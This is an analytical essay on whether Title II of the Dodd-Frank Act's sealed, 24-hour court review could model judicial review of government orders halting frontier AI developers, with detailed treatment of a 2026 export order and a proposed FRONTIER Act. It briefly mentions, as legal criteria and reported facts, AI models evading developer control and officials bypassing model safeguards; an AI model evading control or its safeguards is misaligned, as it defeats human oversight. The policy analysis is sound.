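# Court Review of an Emergency AI Halt: Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act as a Model

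## Why a bank-failure law is considered as a model for stopping an AI developer

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, lets the federal government seize and wind up a failing financial company whose collapse would endanger the wider financial system. Unless the company consents, the Treasury Secretary must first petition a federal judge in secret, and the petition is granted automatically if the judge has not ruled within 24 hours. Congress wrote the law with firms like the investment bank Lehman Brothers in mind, and nothing in it concerns artificial intelligence, but its court procedure is relevant to AI policy.

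A halt order is a government order that a named AI developer stop or restrict training, releasing or internally using a model. The likely targets are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. American lawmakers have begun to draft such powers. Computer Weekly reported that the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm. Anyone drafting such a power has to decide what role a court should play. In one existing law, Title II, Congress has already decided this for a large company and a deadline measured in hours.

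### Lehman Brothers and the gap in the law

Lehman Brothers was the fourth-largest investment bank in the United States when it failed in September 2008. Firms like Lehman fund long-term investments largely with short-term loans. When lenders begin to doubt such a firm, each has reason to demand its money before the others do, and the firm must sell its assets at whatever price it can get. This is called a run, and it can spread because large financial firms lend to and trade with one another, and because forced sales lower the value of assets that other firms also hold.

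Over the weekend of 12 September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked for a private buyer for Lehman, and regulators signaled that they would offer no public money. The search failed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis*, Bank of America bought a different troubled investment bank, and British regulators would not let Barclays buy Lehman without a shareholder vote. Lehman declared bankruptcy on 15 September, and the Dow Jones index fell more than 500 points that day. A money market fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer value its shares at the customary one dollar. This set off a $300 billion run on other such funds, which were a main source of short-term cash for large companies. The next day the Federal Reserve announced an $85 billion credit line for the insurer AIG in return for 79.9 percent of the company.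 Six months earlier, it had lent money to arrange the sale of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, to JP Morgan. The government had now tried both of its options, rescuing a firm at public risk and letting one collapse, and found neither satisfactory.

For an ordinary bank there was a third option, a takeover by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits. The FDIC has dealt with more than 3,500 bank failures since 1933. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) compares its routine to an assembly line, in which the agency takes over a failing bank on Friday evening and reopens it on Monday morning. But before 2010 the agency could do this only for institutions with insured deposits, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Orderly Liquidation Authority*. Lehman had to use the bankruptcy courts, which work in public and can take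 years. An exemption in bankruptcy law may have made things worse, according to *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II*, the Columbia law professor Thomas Merrill's 2013 testimony to a House committee. Bankruptcy normally freezes creditors' claims, but the freeze did not cover certain complex financial contracts, so the firms on the other side of those contracts had strong reason to get out quickly.

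Title II extended powers like the FDIC's to cover financial companies that are not insured banks. Wallison (2016), in *Title II of Dodd-Frank*, describes it as a reaction to the chaos after Lehman's bankruptcy, which the law's sponsors believed had caused the panic. Public anger at the rescues also contributed to the law. The Senate Banking Committee's *The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010) listed ending "too big to fail" and bailouts among the bill's stated purposes. The committee's chairman, Christopher Dodd, promised that if a giant company failed, its managers would lose their jobs, its creditors and shareholders would take losses, and taxpayers would not pay.

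A receiver is the body that takes control of a seized company, and under Title II it is normally the FDIC. The receiver can run the business, hire and fire, freeze debt collection, move the healthy parts into a temporary "bridge" company, sell assets and settle creditors' claims. The company must be liquidated, its directors and the officers responsible for the failure must leave, and shareholders can receive nothing until everyone ahead of them has been paid in full. The business itself can continue. Zhang explains that the FDIC plans to put only a group's parent company into receivership while its subsidiaries keep operating.

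### How a judge came into it

When the government has the power to seize a company, the law can require a court to review the decision before the government acts (prior review) or provide for review afterward (later review). Due process, the Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure, normally requires notice and a hearing when the government takes someone's life, liberty or property. In an emergency, Merrill explains, the government may act first if notice and a fair hearing follow promptly. Article III of the Constitution creates the federal courts and limits them to judicial work, so a statute that leaves judges little to do except approve an official's decision may conflict with it. During a case, a court may also keep a filing off the public record (a sealed filing) or suspend a decision while someone challenges it (a stay).

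The Obama administration's draft of July 2009 provided for court review after a receiver was appointed. The Treasury Secretary would appoint the receiver on the recommendation of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, and the company would then have 30 days to ask a court to undo the appointment. The draft didn't limit the questions the court could consider or the time it could take. The law on bank seizures already worked this way, and banks hardly ever sued. The House kept this arrangement in the bill it passed on 11 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Regulatory Reform and the 111th Congress*.

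The Senate wanted judges to review the Secretary's decision before it took effect. Its bill of April 2010 sent the Secretary's petition to a panel of three judges from the bankruptcy court in Delaware. The Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, called this "a substantial change" in a letter that a senator read on the floor (Congressional Record, 2010). The committee's report gave only one reason for the panel, which was that the threshold for using the new power should be very high. Because an open hearing could start the run that the law was meant to prevent, the bill sealed the petition, gave the panel 24 hours to rule, made disclosure a crime and ruled out any stay during an appeal.

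Bankruptcy judges serve fixed terms and are not Article III judges. For constitutional purposes, Merrill sees little difference between them and hearing officers inside a government department, so he finds the restrictions on the Delaware panel less troubling than they look. On 5 May 2010, Dodd and the committee's senior Republican, Richard Shelby, proposed an amendment that moved the petition to an Article III court, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but kept the secrecy and the 24-hour limit. The amendment also replaced the panel's test, whether "substantial evidence" supported the Secretary's finding, with arbitrary-and-capricious review, a deferential standard under which the court upholds a decision that is reasoned and supported, even if the court would have decided differently. Neither senator explained the change.

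In June 2010 negotiators from the two chambers met to merge their bills. The House side pressed twice to remove the Senate's requirement for prior court review, and gave way after the Senate refused both times. Merrill suspects that at least one senator had made a judge's approval a condition of voting for the bill, which needed 60 votes to get past a filibuster; the final version passed the Senate by 60 to 39. This is a reasonable guess from the circumstances, but the public record does not show who wanted an Article III judge, or why.

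Merrill criticizes the statute, so his history needs some checking, but it is mostly accurate. The Congressional Record confirms the Delaware panel, and the dates of the bills fit his sequence. However, he dates the Senate's vote on its bill to 27 May 2010 instead of 20 May, and he has Dodd chairing the Finance Committee instead of the Banking Committee. His account of the exchange between the negotiators is based on his reading of their written offers. Zhang's account is similar but draws partly on Merrill's, so it adds little independent support.

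If the history is right, the court step in Title II reached its final form through late bargaining, and no one stated a reason for the last and most important change. Its passage by Congress is therefore weak evidence that it is a good way to check an emergency power. Merrill calls it an "unforced legislative error" and would restore the House version.

### A procedure without a track record

The government has never used Title II, so its court procedure is untested. Zhang's June 2026 article calls it a "never-before-used" tool, and there is no sign that it was used between then and late 2026. There is no known petition, so there is no record of how a company would prepare its defence in a day or what a judge would do with the file.

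Title II probably came closest to being used in March 2023, when depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies with about $200 billion in assets. The bank had insured deposits and so fell under the older law, but Title II can reach a bank's parent company, and Zhang argues that the FDIC could have used it. Regulators instead protected all the bank's depositors, including those above the insurance limit, and opened an emergency lending facility for the whole sector. Zhang argues that they did this because officials will not experiment in a panic. They do not know how far the trouble will spread, well-connected people are demanding a rescue, and a mistake could put millions out of work, so they fall back on what has worked before.

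Something similar could happen to a halt power. An official using it for the first time would also be acting under pressure and on poor information, with no idea how the courts would respond. The parallel is only partial, because part of Zhang's explanation is that bailouts were a familiar alternative, and it is not clear what the equivalent would be for a dangerous AI model. Still, a drafter who copies Title II because it looks like a proven emergency power would be making a mistake.

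### How far a halt resembles a seizure

Nobody appears to have proposed Title II as a template for halting AI work. The closest proposal is New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan to update the treatment of failed institutions for "the age of artificial intelligence", but it would turn those institutions into public utilities rather than halt AI work. Comparing a Title II seizure to an AI halt is therefore an analogy, not an established proposal, and its usefulness depends on how similar the two problems are.

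An order to take over a failing financial company has much in common with an order to halt an AI developer. Both may have to take effect faster than ordinary litigation allows. Silicon Valley Bank announced its losses on a Wednesday, and by Sunday evening the government had decided how to handle its failure. A developer could likewise finish training a model, or release it, well before a normal lawsuit reached a hearing. In both cases the facts are technical, experts will disagree about them, and the company holds much of the evidence. In 2023 regulators could not easily tell whether one bank had been badly run or was the first to fail from a wider problem, since rising interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds. Officials deciding what alarming test results imply about a model would face similar uncertainty.

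Both orders also apply to one named company and can cause enormous losses. Investors in a seized firm may lose everything, and a halted developer may lose revenue, customers and its lead over rivals that are still working. A government that can do this overnight can also threaten to do it to punish a critic or help a competitor, which is the main reason to involve a judge. Merrill notes that courts almost never hear challenges to ordinary bank seizures, but that the right to bring one probably helps deter abuse of the power.

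There are important differences, however. A government can lift a halt, while a liquidation is practically permanent, so a court could later repair more of the harm from a mistaken halt, though not the lost time. A receivership changes who controls a company and tries to keep its business going, whereas a halt stops the work but leaves the owners in control. News of a bank's trouble can itself make the bank fail, but it is much less obvious that news of a halt would make a model more dangerous.

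The last difference is that insolvency is easier to prove, because it has accounting measures and catastrophic AI risk has few. At the end of 2022, more than 90 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, and over 40 percent of its assets were in holdings that lost value whenever interest rates rose. Zhang's chart of those two ratios shows the bank well apart from others of its size. No comparable pair of numbers would identify an AI model as dangerous. Whether one financial firm's failure would bring down others is also hard to measure, but Title II leaves that question to the Secretary. The judge decides only whether the company counts as a financial company and whether it is in default or close to it. In an AI case, most of the dispute would be about a question that is similarly hard to measure.

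## How a Title II petition runs, from the Secretary's finding to the court's ruling

Section 5383 of title 12 of the U.S. Code governs the decision to seize a company, and section 5382 governs the court's review of that decision. Congress has not amended section 5382 since 2010, and PolicyRisk's *§5382 Judicial Review*, a summary updated in September 2026, describes the same steps as the statute.

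### The regulators' vote and the Secretary's findings

A seizure begins when the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and the FDIC consider, on their own initiative or at the Secretary's request, whether to recommend that the Secretary appoint the FDIC as receiver (U.S. Code, *§ 5383. Systemic risk determination*). Under section 5383(a)(1)(A), at least two-thirds of the governors then in office and, in a separate vote, at least two-thirds of the FDIC directors then in office must approve the recommendation.

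Who casts the second vote depends on the type of company. If the company or its largest US subsidiary is a securities broker or dealer, two-thirds of the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission must agree, and the FDIC is only consulted. If either is an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve. That office is part of the Treasury, so the Federal Reserve's vote is then the only one from outside the Secretary's department.

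The recommendation must be in writing and cover the eight subjects listed in section 5383(a)(2). Among other things, the regulators must assess how close the company is to default, how its default would affect financial stability and poorer communities, whether a private rescue is likely, and why bankruptcy would not be appropriate. They must also recommend what the government should do.

The Secretary then consults the President and makes the determination. Section 5383(b) obliges the Secretary to go ahead after finding all of the following:

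1. The company is in default or in danger of default.
2. Its failure, if handled under ordinary law such as bankruptcy, would seriously harm financial stability in the United States.
3. No viable private-sector alternative, such as a buyer, is available to prevent the default.
4. The effect on creditors, shareholders, trading partners and other market participants is appropriate, given what the seizure would do for financial stability.
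5. A Title II liquidation would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account how well it would work, what it would cost the Treasury and whether it would encourage others to take excessive risks.
6. A federal regulator has ordered the company to convert all of its convertible debt covered by the order. (Convertible debt is debt that can turn into shares.)
7. The company meets the statute's definition of a financial company.

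The sixth finding is easy to miss, and *Bankruptcy* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, leaves it out of its list. The finding is also oddly drafted. Read literally, it requires a regulator to have ordered the company to convert its convertible debt, but the section makes no provision for a company that has none.

Because the judge reviews only the first and seventh findings, their definitions matter most in court. Under section 5383(c)(4), a company is in default or in danger of it if any of four conditions is met: it has entered bankruptcy or probably soon will; it has suffered, or is likely to suffer, losses that would use up all or nearly all of its capital, with no reasonable prospect of avoiding this; its assets are, or are likely to be, worth less than it owes; or it cannot, or probably will not be able to, pay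 its debts as they come due. Each condition can rest on a forecast, so a company that has paid every bill on time can still be in danger of default.

The definition of a financial company in the U.S. Code's *§ 5381. Definitions* covers companies organized under US law that are bank holding companies, other firms that the Federal Reserve supervises, and companies whose business is predominantly financial. A company in the last group must get at least 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities. This part of the case has a fairly close counterpart in an AI halt, because bills also define frontier developers by numerical thresholds.

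These steps all come before a judge is involved, and they include most of Title II's checks. Two bodies must agree in writing, by large majorities, before the Secretary can decide anything. A drafter who copied section 5382 into a halt statute without section 5383 would keep the court review but drop the required votes, and the judge's narrow review makes more sense when others have already had to agree. A halt statute would need to name the bodies that must agree, and they would have to know enough about AI models for their votes to be a meaningful check.

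### The board's choice

After making the determination, the Secretary notifies the FDIC and the company. Under section 5382(a)(1)(A)(i), if the company's board of directors "acquiesces or consents," the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver without involving a court. Otherwise, the Secretary must go to court.

The section gives the board no minimum time to decide. It also does not define acquiescence, so it is unclear whether a board that fails to answer by the Treasury's deadline has acquiesced. A lawyer for the company would want to send a written refusal, because under section 5382(a)(2)(A)(ii) a company that acquiesced or consented also loses its right to appeal.

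Section 5387 also makes consent safer for the directors personally. They are not liable to shareholders or creditors for acquiescing or consenting in good faith to the receivership, but the section does not protect directors who refuse (FindLaw, *12 U.S.C. § 5387*).

Suppose a director has a few hours to decide whether to consent to a receivership. If she votes to consent, the shareholders may lose everything, but they cannot sue her for that vote as long as she acted in good faith. If she votes to refuse and the company's position worsens during the fight, creditors may argue that the delay cost them money, and she would have to rely on ordinary corporate law defenses. She would lose her seat in any receivership, so avoiding a lawsuit is a stronger reason to consent than keeping her seat.

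The protection covers only the directors' decision to consent. It does not excuse whatever they did to get the company into trouble, and section 5384(a)(3) requires the FDIC and other agencies to make the people responsible bear losses, including through damages claims and recovery of pay. The protection is sensible because without it, directors might oppose a justified seizure just to show shareholders that they had resisted, and every case would take up a day in court.

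Still, this protection favors consent, and contested petitions would probably be uncommon even if the government started using Title II. A similar protection might influence an AI developer's board even more, because after a halt its shareholders could sue or replace the directors who agreed to it. If most boards consented, judges would rarely examine a halt, and the public might never learn whether the evidence for it was sound. To create at least some judicial record, a drafter could require the government to file agreed halts with the court as well.

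### The sealed petition and the hearing

If the board refuses, the Secretary petitions the federal district court in Washington, D.C., through the Justice Department. No other court can hear the case, wherever the company is based. Section 5382(a)(1)(A)(ii) requires the Secretary to file the petition under seal and present "all relevant findings" along with the regulators' recommendation. It does not mention the material behind the findings, such as cash-flow figures or examiners' reports, so a judge might have to ask for it.

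Under clause (iii), the court must proceed "on a strictly confidential basis," with no public disclosure beforehand. The company must receive notice and may oppose the petition at a hearing. The statute leaves almost everything else open, including whether the company can call witnesses or question the government's experts, how long the hearing should last, and how soon the company must receive a copy of the petition. The last omission could hurt the company, because the 24 hours start when the court receives the petition, even if the company's lawyers get it later.

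Finally, the judge must decide whether the Secretary's findings that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that it is a financial company, were arbitrary and capricious. Bracewell's *Post-Election Update*, a law firm's comment written after the 2012 election, lists only the default finding as reviewable, but clause (iii) names both. The court does not review the Secretary's other findings, so the company cannot ask the judge to rule, for example, that a buyer was ready to step in.

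Section 5382(a)(1)(C) makes it a crime to recklessly disclose the Secretary's determination, the petition, or the fact that court proceedings are pending. The penalty is a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The ban applies from the moment of the determination, so it covers the hours before any petition, when the board is deciding what to do. Directors who want advice from outside lawyers or a last offer from a possible buyer have to be careful about whom they tell.

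### How the 24 hours can end

If the judge decides that the two findings were not arbitrary and capricious, the judge must immediately issue an order authorizing the Secretary to appoint the FDIC as receiver, under clause (iv)(I). The judge must also put written reasons on the record as soon as the proceedings end and give copies to both sides.

If the judge finds either of them arbitrary and capricious, clause (iv)(II) requires the judge to immediately give the Secretary a written statement of each reason. The Secretary then gets an immediate opportunity to amend and refile the petition. The statute does not limit the number of attempts, and section 5382(b) required the court to write rules giving the Secretary an "ongoing opportunity" to refile. In GAO's chart of the process, a refiled petition goes back to the court for another review, and if the Secretary gives up, the company goes into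 bankruptcy or another ordinary insolvency process. The 24-hour limit runs from receipt of "the petition," so a refiled petition presumably starts a new 24 hours, although the section does not state this. A refusal may therefore not last, since the Secretary can use the judge's written reasons to correct the petition.

If the judge does not rule within 24 hours, the petition is granted by operation of law under clause (v). The Secretary must then appoint the FDIC as receiver, and the liquidation begins without further notice. Because the court has made no decision, nobody has to write reasons, and the company loses without learning what the judge thought of its arguments.

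After a ruling or an automatic approval, the losing side has 30 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington and can then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Both courts can review only the same two findings, and the seizure goes ahead during the appeals.

Congress gets its first formal notice within 24 hours of the appointment. Section 5383(c)(2) requires the Secretary to send a written summary of the reasons to the party leaders in both chambers and to two committees. The FDIC must report within 60 days on the company's finances and its plans, and publish the report with confidential material protected. GAO must also review the basis for the Secretary's determination. These reports cover matters the court cannot review, including the effect on creditors and on other firms' incentives, but they come after the FDIC has taken control of the company. The receivership ends after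 three years unless the FDIC extends it, which it can do for up to two more years, or longer to finish a lawsuit.

### The court's own rules

Section 5382(b) gave the court six months to adopt rules for these cases, including rules to make sure that it meets the deadline. The judges adopted Local Civil Rule 85 on 19 January 2011, two days before the six months were up. *Dodd-Frank Resolution Authority*, a Credit Slips blog post from February 2011, called the rules "skeletal" and complained that half the text repeated the statute. GAO described the rules in similar but more polite terms.

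The rule did add an important requirement that the Treasury warn the court, under seal, at least 48 hours before filing a petition. Officials of the court, the only one Congress authorized to hear these petitions, told GAO that the judges needed time to prepare because theirs was a fairly small court that heard few business cases and few large bankruptcies. A court asked to review AI halts would probably have even less experience with its subject.

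In March 2011 the FDIC and the Treasury wrote to object that a company could become insolvent too quickly for the Treasury to promise two days' warning. They also worried about Rule 6 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which extends a time limit that would end on a weekend or holiday to the next business day. If that rule applied, the court could take until Monday to rule on a petition filed on a Friday evening, and the agencies thought such a delay could seriously damage the financial system.

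The court conceded both points in its revised rule of 6 July 2011. The rule requires 48 hours' warning only "to the extent feasible," and it excludes Rule 6, so the hours run through weekends and holidays. In practice the Treasury will judge what is feasible. The warning goes to the court, so it helps the judges prepare, but it doesn't help the company unless the Secretary has also told the company by then.

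GAO noted in 2012 that the court had not yet had a chance to test the rule, and it still has not. Later official reports add little. Section 5382(e) required GAO and the Administrative Office of the US Courts, the agency that supports the federal judiciary, to monitor the court's activities and study how to make it more efficient and effective. The Administrative Office published its first report, *Report Pursuant to Section 202(e) of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform*, in July 2011. Its working group presumed that Congress meant the district court in Washington but thought Congress might have had the bankruptcy court in mind. Most of the report compares bankruptcy with Title II, and it concludes that the existing data were too thin to settle Congress's questions.

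Five more reports have followed. The latest is the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e) of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform* (2025), which is mainly about bank failures such as Silicon Valley Bank's and the collapse of cryptocurrency firms. GAO also published its sixth report in July 2025, on changes in the law and large financial companies' plans for their own failure. After fifteen years of official monitoring, neither office has been able to show whether a judge can rule on a petition in a day.

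### A contested petition, hour by hour

To see what the deadline would mean, suppose that lenders start pulling their money out of a large financial company on a Thursday. The regulators vote at noon on Friday, and at 2 p.m. the Secretary makes the determination and notifies the board. The board refuses at 5 p.m., and the court receives the petition at 6 p.m. The Treasury has had no time to warn the court. The statute fixes only the start and end of the schedule below, so a judge could divide the time differently.

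| Time | What happens | Hours used | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6–8 p.m. | The court assigns a judge, who sets a schedule. The company's lawyers receive the petition. | 2 | 22 |
| Friday, 8 p.m.–midnight | The company's lawyers and the judge read the findings and the recommendation. | 4 | 18 |
| Midnight–7 a.m. | The company's lawyers write their opposition. The judge gets some sleep. | 7 | 11 |
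| Saturday, 7–10 a.m. | The judge reads the opposition. The government's lawyers prepare a reply. | 3 | 8 |
| Saturday, 10 a.m.–1 p.m. | The judge holds the hearing. | 3 | 5 |
| Saturday, 1–5 p.m. | The judge decides and writes the reasons. | 4 | 1 |
| Saturday, 5–6 p.m. | The court issues its ruling, with an hour to spare for problems. | 1 | 0 |

The company has eleven hours overnight to answer the petition, four to read it and seven to write a response. Bracewell found it "difficult to imagine" that a company could prepare detailed opposition papers on such a timeline. Its lawyers could point out a mistake in the government's arithmetic or show that a loan had been repaid, but they would not have time to commission a new valuation of the company's assets, even if the dispute is about what those assets are worth. An AI developer contesting a dangerous test result would have the same problem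 if repeating the test took longer than a night.

The judge has about seven hours to read, including the three on Saturday morning, and four to decide and write. This might be enough if the dispute is over whether the company can make a payment due on Monday, but it looks very short if the government's case depends on a forecast of losses across thousands of loans, especially for a judge who seldom hears business cases.

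Two days' warning would help the judge more than the company. The court could choose a judge and clear the calendar in advance, which would save most of the first two hours. The company would gain far more from earlier notice of the Secretary's determination. In this example, it spent three of the four hours between that notice and the filing deciding whether to fight. The Secretary could have allowed it two days or twenty minutes. The company's time to prepare therefore depends partly on the government, which may have been building its case for weeks. A drafter could fix this by requiring a minimum gap between notice and filing.

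Suppose the judge rules against the Secretary at 5 p.m. on Saturday. The Treasury's lawyers could correct the petition and refile it at 8 p.m. If refiling starts a new 24-hour period, that period ends at 8 p.m. on Sunday, about when Monday's trading starts in Tokyo. A Friday filing therefore leaves time for roughly two attempts before the markets reopen. AI development has no weekend break, since a company can train or release a model on any day. The drafter of a halt statute would therefore need some other basis for choosing the number of hours.

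## How an AI halt order can be contested now, and under the bills before Congress

The government has never used Title II, but it has already stopped a company from offering its newest AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading frontier AI developer, to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Export-control law did not require the department to seek a judge's approval first, and it allowed very little court review afterward.

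### The June 2026 export-control order

The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, which cut off American customers too (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. An order that restricted only foreign nationals therefore stopped the release in practice. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days later (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

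Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that the government gave no specific details of its national security concern, which left the company little to rebut. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) states that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic disputed the rationale but complied with the order.

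The label "export control directive" suggests that the Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, although it is unclear which provision it relied on. The Act lets the department restrict exports of commercial technology, and the department's regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. That rule would explain why the order extended to Anthropic's own staff. The regulations also let the department impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it a notice, without writing a new public rule.

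Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the department's functions under the Act from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies would normally ask a court to set aside such an order as arbitrary. Despite similar exemptions, courts have heard constitutional claims and claims that an official exceeded the powers Congress granted. A company in Anthropic's position could therefore argue that the statute does not cover access to a model running on the company's own servers, or that the order violated the Constitution, but not merely that the government's evidence was weak.

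No court is known to have ruled on the June order. If the 2018 Act was its basis, a developer can currently expect less judicial protection against this kind of halt than a failing bank's parent company would get under Title II, even with Title II's 24-hour limit on court review.

### What section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would allow

Six weeks after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which includes a halt procedure designed for AI. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model.

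The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk," a term the bill defines in two steps. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
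- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or a user.

An imminent catastrophic risk is then "a present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, this second step adds very little, because only the risk has to be present or impending, and the harm can be far off. If a model on sale today creates a material risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack in the next five years, the government could argue that this risk is already present. The developer would reply that "imminent" has to mean something, and a judge might well agree, but a drafter could avoid the dispute by requiring the harm itself to be close.

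The power in section 8 would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new position, could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. Section 8 would therefore not cover an equally dangerous model trained with less computation.

Section 8 has no counterpart to the regulators' votes in Title II. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Under Secretary but can act without that official's agreement. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making the full finding, but this duty applies only once the Secretary has published methods for such assessments, so a Secretary who publishes none can skip it. Some evidence could come from licensed private auditors, which the bill would create for the largest developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains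 that an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

An order can be much narrower than a shutdown, covering only particular users, uses or channels of access, or applying only while certain safeguards are missing. It must describe "with reasonable particularity" what creates the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and the timetable for compliance. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must explain how. By Anthropic's account, the June directive would have failed this requirement.

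Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer therefore could not escape the order by fine-tuning the model slightly and giving it a new name.

### Provisional orders, hearings and final orders

Section 8 divides a halt into two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, a short halt based on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding and without a technical assessment. Before the order is issued, the developer should get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the Secretary decides the danger is too close to wait, the order can come first, but the Secretary must explain the decision in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem. Either way, the order takes effect when the developer receives it.

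The developer then has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order, and the hearing provision makes no exception for classified material. The government has the burden of showing that the order is supported by "adequate evidence", but the bill does not define that phrase.

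These rights are valuable to a developer, and a company facing a Title II petition is not guaranteed most of them. But the Secretary who ordered the halt can also choose the hearing officer and makes the final determination on the developer's challenge.

To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The Secretary must make the full written finding, and can issue the order only after deciding the hearing or after the 10 days pass without an application. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

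At either stage, the Secretary must lift the order if the developer meets the order's conditions or the imminent risk has passed. A developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

The bill sets no penalty for a Secretary who misses the 30-day hearing deadline. Still, delay would hurt the government, because the Secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing is decided, and the provisional order ends after 45 days regardless. Under Title II, by contrast, the government wins if a deadline is missed.

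The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but can redact trade secrets, security details and similar material. The Secretary need not publish provisional orders. The bill does not ban disclosure, so a halted developer could announce the order. Four congressional committees must receive every order, including provisional ones, within three days.

### What a court could review, and when

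Under section 8(k), no court can review, suspend or stay a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The developer can then challenge both orders, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which also hears Title II petitions. *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions this court's exclusive role but omits the bar on earlier review, which is the most important limit on going to court.

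The judge must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing and move as fast as possible, but has no deadline for ruling. The judge reviews the order under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard and can also set it aside if it is otherwise unlawful. The whole order is open to review, including the finding that the model is dangerous, whereas a Title II judge can review only two of the Secretary's findings.

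A temporary stay would be harder to get than in an ordinary case. Courts usually decide whether to grant one by considering how likely the challenger is to win and how much harm it would suffer in the meantime. Section 8 allows the court to stay a final order "only if the court determines" that it is arbitrary or unlawful. Taken literally, this means the developer must win its case before it can get a stay. Either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 30 days of the judgment.

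The exception headed "Constitutional claims" is also narrower than that heading suggests. It preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue on the first day that Congress had no right to block early review. But the exception does not clearly cover a constitutional objection to a single order, such as a claim that the Secretary halted a model to punish its developer for criticizing the President. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether, so the developer might still get a hearing, but it would first have to spend time arguing that the court could hear the case.

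Section 8(l) may give developers another way into court. Under it, any federal official, including the President, can limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only by following section 8. An action that does not follow section 8 is unenforceable, and the developer can sue over it. A developer could argue, for example, that a provisional order issued without the required notice does not follow section 8, and sue at once. The government would answer that section 8(k) specifically forbids early review of provisional orders. The government probably has the stronger argument, but the bill does not settle the question.

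The exclusivity clause would have stopped the June order only if the government based the order wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. An agency could instead describe its concern as foreign access to sensitive technology, and if its directive gave no detailed reasons, the developer would have little basis for disputing that description. To cover such orders, drafters could apply the clause to any order that halts a frontier model on safety or security grounds, however the agency describes those grounds.

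Disobeying an order as a way to challenge it in court would be very risky. The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so 45 days of violations could cost $450 million. Anyone who willfully violates an order could also face up to 10 years in prison. The developer could not dispute the validity of a final order in an enforcement case.

### Counting the days under the FRONTIER Act

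Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2027 and both sides use all the time they have. The developer applies for a hearing on 11 March, and the Secretary rules against it on 10 April. The provisional order would end on 15 April, so the Secretary issues a final order that day. The developer must wait until then, 45 days into the halt, to ask a court whether the government's evidence was good enough. If it sues that day, the judge must set a schedule by 25 April. The final order ends on 14 July unless the Secretary renews it.

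One provisional order and one final order can last a combined 135 days, and one full renewal would bring the total to 225. A court ruling issued three months after filing would arrive around the day the first final order ended.

The developer can shorten the first stage by applying for a hearing early, because a provisional order also ends seven days after the Secretary decides the hearing. If the developer applies one day after receiving the order, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the order ends by day 38. Each further day of delay in applying moves both dates back by a day. Applying on day 8 or later gains nothing, because the 30 days for a decision and the seven days after it would run to at least day 45, when the order ends anyway.

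Skipping the hearing would not guarantee the developer a faster route to a judge. The Secretary could then issue a final order as early as day 11, but would not have to issue one at all, and could let the provisional order run to day 45. The developer would also lose the right to see the government's evidence early.

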